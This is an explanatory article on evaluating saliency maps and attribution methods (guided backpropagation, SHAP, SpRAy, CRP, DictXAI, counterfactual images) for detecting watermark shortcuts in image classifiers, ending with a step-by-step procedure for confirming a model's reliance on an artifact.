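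The effect depends on the filters being small, because the average of random filters converges much faster for a small patch than for a whole image. In a network where every unit was connected to the whole image, guided backpropagation also produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, the result was worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

The proof assumes random weights, so it doesn't carry over directly to trained networks. For VGG-16, Nie and colleagues argue more loosely that trained filters discard some image patches, such as those without edges, and that the next layer combines the remaining patches in nearly the same way for every class. The map is then a partial copy of the image and hardly depends on the class.

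Their experiments support this. They kept the trained convolutional layers and gave the later layers random weights, and the guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. When they made tiny changes to a picture of a panda so that VGG-16 labeled it "busby", a kind of fur hat, the plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps hardly changed.

The letters of a watermark consist largely of edges, so they should survive this filtering whether or not the network uses the watermark for its decision. A legible watermark on a guided backpropagation map is therefore very weak evidence that the network relies on it. This analysis doesn't explain false alarms from Integrated Gradients or SHAP, which use the true gradient or the network's outputs.

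### Features that help without predicting the label

A map can also highlight a feature that the model really does use but that has no connection with the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe this problem with brain recordings. One sensor records the signal of interest s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. Another sensor records only the heartbeat:

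x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. The heartbeat sensor gets as large a weight as the other sensor, even though its readings contain no information about s. It is a suppressor, like the corner of the picture in the glare example. A surgeon who read the weights as a map of where a brain function is located could cut in the wrong place.

A suppressor can even have a larger weight than an informative feature. In another of their examples, the optimal classifier gave the uninformative sensor twice the weight of the informative one. The informative sensor alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the label, and the two sensors combined reached 0.92.

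*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows that the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score in a two-feature model of this kind. In the heartbeat example, the suppressor's gradient is −1, and its Integrated Gradients score with a zero baseline is −x₂.

One might blame SHAP's usual assumption that features are independent, which is false here. But taking the dependence into account doesn't remove the credit. If s averages zero, the version of SHAP that does so gives the heartbeat sensor a score of

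½ × (s − best estimate of s from x₁ alone)

This is half of the correction that the sensor makes possible. The score is zero only if the sensor wasn't needed.

Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy for linear models, called Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. The covariance between x₂ and s is zero, so the suppressor gets a score of zero. But Pattern is poorly suited to detecting reliance, because it can highlight features that the model ignores. Suppose most dog pictures have a watermark and a model recognizes dogs perfectly without using it. The watermark would still correlate with the model's output, so Pattern would highlight it.

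### A watermark that covers part of the animal

*Feature salience* suggests that an uninformative watermark overlapping the animal could act as a suppressor. In an example with invented numbers, cat fur has a brightness of 0.6 and dog fur has a brightness of 0.4. A translucent watermark is on half of the cat images and half of the dog images, so it doesn't predict the class. It lies partly over the fur and partly over a black background, and brightens both by 0.3.

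| Picture | Fur pixel p | Background pixel q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked cat | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Marked cat | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Unmarked dog | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Marked dog | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The fur pixel alone is not enough to tell cats from dogs, because it is brighter in a marked dog than in an unmarked cat. A model that subtracts the background pixel q from the fur pixel p and answers "cat" when the result is above 0.5 is always right. The gradient of p − q is 1 for the fur pixel and −1 for the background pixel, so a saliency map that ignores signs shows both as equally important.

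Whether this is a false alarm depends on what the tester edits. Erasing only the background part of the watermark from a marked dog raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7, so the model answers "cat". Removing the whole watermark lowers both pixels by 0.3 and leaves the score at 0.4. This model therefore doesn't rely on the watermark, although it would make mistakes without the background pixel.

An intervention test must therefore remove the entire watermark, including the part covering the animal, where the image is harder to restore. Erasing only the easy part could make a model without a shortcut look like it has one.

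It is unclear how much suppression matters in real image classifiers. Wilming and colleagues proved their results for a linear model with two features and left nonlinear models to future work. Suppression can't be the main explanation for the false alarms in the experiment by Clark and colleagues, because the saliency maps highlighted the watermark most for networks trained without any watermarks.

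### What "important" should mean

Researchers disagree about what a high score should mean in these examples. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the label, and argues that a feature should count as important only if it has such a relation. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues turn this into a requirement that attribution methods give nonzero scores only to features associated with the label.

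A doctor who sees a score on an irrelevant part of a scan may reject a good model, and an engineer may mistake a suppressor for a shortcut and remove something that makes the model more accurate. A saliency map doesn't distinguish suppressors from shortcuts. Testing the map by deleting the features it ranks highest doesn't distinguish them either, because deleting a suppressor also makes the model worse.

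Defenders of attribution reply that a map describes what the model computes, and that the model p − q does use the background pixel. A developer who wanted to drop unused inputs would need to know this. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice of Shapley value depends on the application, since attributions can be faithful to the model or to the data.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes interventional and conditional Shapley values as answers to different questions. Interventional values concern how the prediction changes if someone sets a feature to its baseline value, while conditional values concern how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the feature's value.

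Suppose a website always puts both a logo and its address on a picture, and a model uses only the logo. Interventional values give the address a score of zero, while conditional values split the score equally between the two, because seeing the address reveals that the logo is there. Interventional values are the right choice for measuring reliance. However, calculating them involves pictures with a logo and no address, which never occur in the data, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this objection in work on risk management, while Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended interventional values for almost all uses.

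Much of the disagreement about suppressors disappears once the question is precise. For the model p − q, the answers are as follows.

| Question | Answer | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model need the background pixel? | Yes | Edit that pixel alone |
| Does the whole watermark affect its score? | No | Add or remove the whole watermark |
| Is the watermark associated with a class? | No | Count the marked pictures in each class |
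| Will it fail on pictures without watermarks? | No | Test it on such pictures |

Both sides could accept every row of this table. Haufe and colleagues themselves say that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses. They also describe a model like this one as unaffected by changes to its suppressor. That is true if the other feature changes along with the suppressor, but false if someone edits the suppressor alone.

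The remaining disagreement is about what people may conclude from a map in practice. A developer may regard the background pixel's high score as correct, but someone inspecting an unfamiliar model will probably read it as a warning about the watermark. It is also unclear which trained networks have maps that track reliance closely enough to be useful. A theoretical answer would require assumptions about what training does to a network, because an architecture can represent too broad a range of networks. Bilodeau and colleagues call developing methods that are both efficient and provably reliable a major open challenge.

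## Comparing many maps at once, and methods that go beyond pixels

Someone who reads saliency maps one at a time can easily miss an artifact that appears in only a few pictures. Several methods therefore compare all the maps of a class. Others explain predictions using image parts and patterns that are easier to recognize than a patch of bright pixels.

### Clustering the maps of a class

SpRAy, short for spectral relevance analysis, sorts a class's maps into groups, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of hundreds of maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who developed it, describe these steps:

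1. Compute an LRP map for every picture in the class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, which makes them faster to compare.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering.
4. Inspect the groups that stand clearly apart from the rest.

Spectral clustering begins by linking each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is about log n for n maps. Let wᵢⱼ be 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The matrix L has each map's number of links on its diagonal and −wᵢⱼ everywhere else. If v assigns a number to each map, then

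vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)², summed over all linked pairs

Suppose the maps of tagged horses have no links to the other maps. Giving every tagged map a 1 and every other map a 0 makes this sum zero, because linked maps have the same number. L therefore has one eigenvalue of zero for each completely separate group. In real data a few links usually cross between groups, so these eigenvalues are close to zero. A jump in the sorted eigenvalues, called an eigengap, suggests how many groups there are.

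For the horse classifier, Lapuschkin and colleagues found four groups. One showed horses with riders, one showed hurdles, and two showed the copyright tag. Large eigengaps also led them to the airplane padding shortcut. They write that SpRAy produces this kind of summary without human interaction, but a person still has to recognize a group of bright corners as a tag.

Clustering suits an artifact that only a minority of pictures carry. If 4% of a class's maps have a bright corner, the corner is only 4% as bright in the average map, but it keeps its full brightness when those maps form their own group. The group can be small. Each picture has about log n links, which is about 7 for a class of 1,300, so eight marked pictures can link only to one another. With fewer than eight, some links must lead to unmarked pictures.

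Even when there are enough marked pictures, their maps form a separate group only if they resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. In the stop sign experiment by Gautam and colleagues, SpRAy failed when a fifth of the signs had the yellow square.

Clustering can't correct a false alarm that occurs in every map. If LRP highlights a watermark because of its sharp edges, the watermarked pictures may form a neat cluster even though the watermark doesn't affect the model's output. Running the same clustering on the output of an edge detector would be an easy way to check for this.

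To extend SpRAy to ImageNet, Anders and colleagues ranked classes by how clearly their clusters separate, so people could start with the most suspicious ones. This led them to the carton watermark, but also to the garbage truck watermark, which had little effect in their intervention test.

### Artifacts that change position

SpRAy compares maps position by position, so a watermark whose position varies between images can end up in several groups. The tag on the horse pictures formed two groups because it appeared in different places in portrait and landscape pictures.

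If two maps are identical except that one has a bright cell of strength m marking the watermark, the distance between them is m. If both maps have such a cell, but in different corners, the distance is √(m² + m²), or about 1.4m. Each marked map is therefore closer to an unmarked map than to the other marked one. Shrinking the maps helps when the watermark shifts by a few pixels, because it may stay within one cell, but not when it can appear in any corner.

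Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, avoid this problem by grouping pixels by what they show. Software first divides each picture into named segments, such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark". For each segment, they calculate

segment score = |sum of the map's scores in the segment / number of pixels in the segment|

A Segment Attribution Table is made by ranking the segments within each picture and averaging the ranks over many pictures. It can show that watermarks matter wherever they appear.

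To test it, they trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. They then computed LRP maps for zebra pictures that all had the watermark. A rank of 1 means that the watermark scored highest of the 12 kinds of segment.

| Training zebras with the watermark | Watermark's average rank |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.50 |
| 10% | 9.74 |
| 15% | 4.98 |
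| 20% | 3.88 |
| 25% | 2.27 |
| 50% | 1.92 |

The watermark ranked near the bottom for the network that had never seen it, which is encouraging after the false alarms in the experiment by Clark and colleagues. This may be because Hinns and Martens average the signed scores before dropping the sign, so positive and negative scores inside the watermark cancel. It may also be because they compare the watermark with parts of the animal. A watermark could score twice as high as the average pixel and still rank below the eyes and mane. Hinns and Martens did not include a balanced network, which would have been a better test of false alarms.

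They also compared accuracy on test pictures with and without the watermark, a form of intervention test. The difference was only 3.6 percentage points at 25% and rose to 50 points at 100%, where the network relied on the watermark alone. Hinns and Martens conclude that the tables reveal the shortcut earlier than accuracy does. This is true, but accuracy changes only when the network's prediction switches between horse and zebra. The average change in the zebra score might have revealed the shortcut just as early.

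The experiment doesn't show that the tables can reveal an unknown watermark, because the researchers prompted the segmentation software to look for one. A team that doesn't suspect a watermark would have to let the software choose its own segments, and the watermark might not be one of them.

The averaging method also matters. One option in the paper ranks a segment last in every picture where the software doesn't find it. Suppose 20% of the pictures have a watermark, and it ranks first in those and last, at twelfth, in the rest. Its average rank is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 12 = 9.8, about the same as for a network that ignores it. Averaging only over the pictures that contain the watermark gives a rank of 1. Hinns and Martens report both averages for this reason.

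In another experiment, they used pictures of six actions that usually happen in a particular place, such as climbing on rock. They compared a network trained on these pictures with one also trained on pictures of some of the actions in other places. The person ranked higher for the less biased network in all three classes they examined. A team with only one model couldn't make that comparison, and people would still rank below some parts of the scenery even in a considerably improved network.

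### Looking for evidence outside the object

Some methods try to flag suspicious pictures automatically by separating the features that belong to the object from those that don't.

In *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts*, Dammu and Shah (2023) train a small extra model for each class to predict when the classifier will misclassify a picture. They use the extra model's SHAP values to draw a second map that is supposed to highlight features of the class itself. If this map differs enough from the Grad-CAM map of a correctly classified picture, they flag the picture. In their examples, the classifier recognized rackets by the tennis court and trains by the tracks.

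The method flagged roughly 35 to 40% of each test set. Many flags repeated the same few associations, but people would still have to sort them, and Dammu and Shah leave measuring how many are real to future work. They also acknowledge that the extra model may treat a shortcut as a genuine feature if the dataset has no counterexamples. This could happen if every cat image and no dog image had a watermark.

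*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* deletes one token, or image patch, at a time and measures how much the probability of the correct class falls, instead of using gradient maps. This avoids filling the gap with grey, which could itself affect the prediction.

They then compare the influence of tokens inside a box around the object with that of tokens outside it. One score is the average influence outside the box divided by the average inside, and another is the largest influence outside divided by the largest inside. A value above 1 suggests that the model relies on something other than the object.

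The choice of score matters for a small watermark. Suppose 98 tokens lie inside the box and 98 outside. One outside token contains a logo and has an influence of 0.3, and the other outside tokens have none. The inside tokens average 0.05, with a maximum of 0.2. Dividing the outside maximum by the inside maximum gives 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, but dividing the averages gives (0.3/98)/0.05, or about 0.06, which would hide the logo's influence.

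The deletions measure real changes in the output, so they don't carry over false alarms from a gradient or LRP map. But someone has to draw the boxes, and the method will not flag a watermark printed across the object. It can also underestimate a watermark that covers several tokens, because deleting one token leaves the rest of the watermark in place, as with occlusion on a fine grid.

### Patterns inside the network

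Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) aims to show which property of a bright patch matters. It splits an LRP map according to the network's internal filters, which each respond to certain patterns.

An analyst runs LRP from the output back to a chosen layer, keeps only the relevance that passes through one filter, and continues back to the pixels. This gives a separate map for that filter. To find out what the filter responds to, the analyst looks at the pictures that activate it most. If they all have watermarks, the filter probably detects watermarks.

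This should help with artifacts whose position varies between pictures, because a convolutional filter can respond to the same pattern anywhere in a picture. Researchers can also test a filter by switching it off, as they did with the watermark filters in the network that recognized safes. But this measures the network's reliance on the filter, which may respond to several unrelated patterns. Researchers would still need to add the watermark to pictures and remove it to measure reliance on the watermark itself.

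An analyst can use CRP without already suspecting a watermark, but must look through many filters and recognize what their pictures have in common. CRP also starts from LRP scores, so errors in how LRP distributes relevance can carry over.

### A dictionary of image parts

DictXAI still explains using the picture, but with patterns from a dictionary instead of individual pixels. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, partly because internal filters are hard to interpret and differ between networks. In their experiment with handwritten digits, the dictionary had 400 patterns learned from the pictures, which could include strokes of a digit and parts of a watermark.

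The method writes a picture x as a weighted sum of dictionary patterns d₁, d₂, …, plus a remainder d₀:

x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + d₀

It chooses the weights to keep the remainder small while using few patterns. Because the remainder stays in the sum, the model receives exactly the original picture. One can then calculate each pattern's relevance from the pixels' LRP scores Rᵢ:

relevance of pattern j = Σ (αⱼdⱼᵢ/xᵢ) × Rᵢ, summed over the pixels i

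Here dⱼᵢ is the pattern's value at pixel i. The formula divides each pixel's relevance among the patterns that make up the pixel, so if LRP wrongly highlights a watermark, the patterns that form it will receive that relevance too.

#### Removing a watermark from the digit 6

Schnake and colleagues used 5,000 pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They put a watermark on every training picture of a 6 and trained five small networks. They did this for each of three watermarks: a horizontal stripe, a dotted line that changed position, and a signature in the bottom right corner.

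They then tried to use the explanations to remove the watermark from the pictures. They measured how strongly each dictionary pattern's relevance overlapped with the watermark, deleted the patterns with the highest overlap, and trained again on the cleaned pictures. They did the same with LRP pixels, SHAP patches and three methods based on waves or wavelets. In the final test set, the watermark appeared on 20% of the pictures, spread over all ten digits, so it no longer indicated a 6.

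| Watermark | Dictionary patterns removed at the best result | LRP pixels removed at the best result | Accuracy gap between DictXAI and training without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal stripe | 2.8% | 7.5% | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% | 9.6% | 0.0 points |
| Signature | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.2 points |

For the signature, 1.0% is only four patterns. By comparison, if the digits are equally common, a network that identified a 6 only by its watermark would get about 26% of these test pictures wrong, because it would label marked pictures of other digits as 6 (18% of the total) and miss the unmarked 6s (8%). DictXAI therefore removed nearly all of the problem, more accurately than the other methods did.

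The moving line needed the most patterns, probably because each pattern covers only one fixed position. DictXAI can handle a moving artifact, but doesn't automatically treat it as the same artifact in each position.

This experiment tests how well methods remove a known watermark, not whether they can discover one. The researchers gave every method a mask showing exactly where the watermark was. They also reported each method's result at the number of deleted patterns that worked best on the final test, which a real team wouldn't know.

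Since the mask was available and MNIST digits are white on black, a simpler alternative would have been to paint the watermark's pixels black. This would have restored the background almost perfectly wherever the mark didn't touch the digit. The pixel and patch methods instead left grey areas and sharp boundaries, which may explain part of DictXAI's advantage.

The description of the retraining is also inconsistent. The main text describes training new networks from scratch, while the supplement describes further training of the old ones on cleaned versions of the watermarked test pictures. The final test probably used the same digits, in which case the accuracies are too high for all the methods. The comparison between the methods is more reliable than the small gaps in the last column.

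It is also unclear whether the method would work on ordinary photographs. Schnake and colleagues note that larger pictures may require far more patterns, and the current version needs pictures of a fixed size.

### Pictures that the model would accept as another class

Methods that generate counterfactual images don't need pictures with the watermark, unlike all those above. They alter a picture until the model assigns it to another class, and the alterations can reveal what the model associates with that class.

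*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* starts with a picture x and searches for an altered picture x′ that maximizes the probability of the chosen class, subject to

(Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|^1.5)^(1/1.5) ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the new picture close to the original. The exponent of 1.5 is a compromise. With an exponent of 1, the search changes a few pixels to unnatural colors, and with 2 it tends to alter the whole background.

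The method requires an adversarially robust network, which is trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. An ordinary network's confidence in the new class can become very high without any change to the image that a person would recognize. The robust network in the study was less accurate on ImageNet than an ordinary ResNet50, at 57.5% against 76.0%.

#### The Granny Smith watermark

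The researchers found the iStockphoto watermark in the training pictures after text kept appearing in pictures altered to raise the network's confidence in "Granny Smith". In one case, the altered picture of a bell pepper gained such text, and the network became 94% confident that it was a Granny Smith. Adding only the watermark to the bell pepper picture made the network 65% confident that it was an apple.

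They then added the watermark to the test pictures and ran three networks on them. Precision is the share of pictures labeled "Granny Smith" that were Granny Smiths, and recall is the share of Granny Smiths the network recognized.

| Network | Overall accuracy | Precision for Granny Smith | Recall for Granny Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.5% → 50.4% | 61.1% → 43.8% | 73.3% → 70.0% |
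| Ordinary ResNet50 | 76.0% → 62.3% | 90.3% → 53.2% | 93.3% → 83.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7, more accurate | 86.6% → 84.1% | 90.3% → 68.3% | 93.3% → 93.3% |

The researchers had found the watermark using only the robust network, so the results for the two ordinary networks show that the shortcut was not specific to robust training.

However, the drop in precision makes the effect look larger than it is. The percentages fit a test set with 30 Granny Smiths, in which the ordinary ResNet50 mislabeled 3 other pictures as Granny Smiths before the change and 22 afterwards. If every class had 30 pictures, the test set had about 30,000, and the model got about 4,100 fewer of them right after the change. Only 19 of the extra mistakes were Granny Smith labels, so nearly all of them involved other classes. The researchers explain that lines in the watermark resemble features of bows, safety pins and reels.

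The watermark seems to raise a picture's "Granny Smith" score, but rarely enough to change the label. The average change in that score would have been a better measure of reliance on the watermark. Testing a different watermark of the same size would also have shown how much of the effect was specific to iStockphoto's.

#### Finding an artifact without a marked picture

The bell pepper had no watermark before the researchers altered it. They found another shortcut the same way with a picture of a coral reef. When they altered the reef towards "tiger shark", a shark appeared, but when they altered it towards "white shark", a grid appeared instead. Many white shark training pictures show parts of the cages that protect divers.

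A saliency map of the coral reef image couldn't have highlighted a cage, because the image didn't contain one. Being able to reveal features that are absent from an image is an advantage for a team that receives a network without its training data, but the team would still need the data, or a guess about the artifact, to interpret a grid or distorted letters.

Counterfactual images are also less likely to raise false alarms from sharp edges in the original picture. The altered picture does get a higher score for the new class, but the search changes many pixels at once, so the visible text may cause only part of the increase. A person also has to interpret the result, and the researchers' study did not ask participants to look for shortcuts. Its 18 participants, all machine learning researchers, judged 38% of the pictures realistic and 63% to contain meaningful features of the new class.

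### How the methods compare

The table shows what the methods needed in the experiments with watermarks and similar artifacts. A method that doesn't require the user to suspect an artifact in advance may still require someone who can recognize it when it appears.

| Method | Did someone have to suspect the artifact? | Did it need marked pictures? | Can it inherit false alarms from saliency maps? | Was there an intervention test? |
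|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, editing the horse tag and changing the airplane padding |
| SpRAy with ranked classes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the garbage truck watermark had little effect |
| Segment Attribution Tables | Yes, to name the segment | Yes | Yes | Yes, comparing accuracy with and without the mark |
| CRP | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, by switching off filters for safes |
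| DictXAI | Yes, to provide the mask | Yes | Yes | Yes, spreading the mark over all digits |
| Token removal | No, but it needs boxes around objects | Yes | No | Partly, by deleting one token at a time |
| Counterfactual images | No | No | No | Yes, pasting the Granny Smith watermark |

Counterfactual images have the best results in the table, but they require a robust network, which is a serious drawback. A team with an ordinary network would have to train a robust one on the same data and then test whether both use the artifact. SpRAy is easier to try first because it works with the network the team already has.

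### From a candidate artifact to confirmed reliance

The evidence supports using these methods to suggest artifacts and using edited pictures to test them. A team could proceed as follows.

1. **Collect candidates from each class separately.** Look at the pictures side by side before looking at clustered maps. If marked pictures are unavailable and a robust network is practical, generate counterfactual images too.

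2. **Count the artifact in every class.** This shows whether it predicts a label. Use the pictures as the model receives them, after cropping and resizing.

3. **Add the artifact to unmarked pictures and remove it from marked ones.** Use pictures from many classes, and edit the whole artifact, including any part that covers the object. Record the score of the suspected class as well as the final label.

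4. **Compare the artifact with a harmless mark.** Put a mark of similar size, contrast and position on the same pictures, and calculate the average of

   S(picture with the artifact) − S(picture with the control mark)

   where S is the score for the suspected class. If both marks merely obstruct the picture, the difference should be close to zero. For removals, erase a similar patch elsewhere to check whether the editing itself changes the score.

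5. **Test the other classes and other versions of the model.** The Chinese watermark affected far more classes than "carton". Training the same network again can also change how much it relies on an artifact, so one version may not represent the next.

6. **Repeat the edits after trying to remove the shortcut.** A cleaner saliency map is not enough. The repair has worked if adding the artifact no longer shifts the score more than the control mark does, and the model still recognizes the objects without it.
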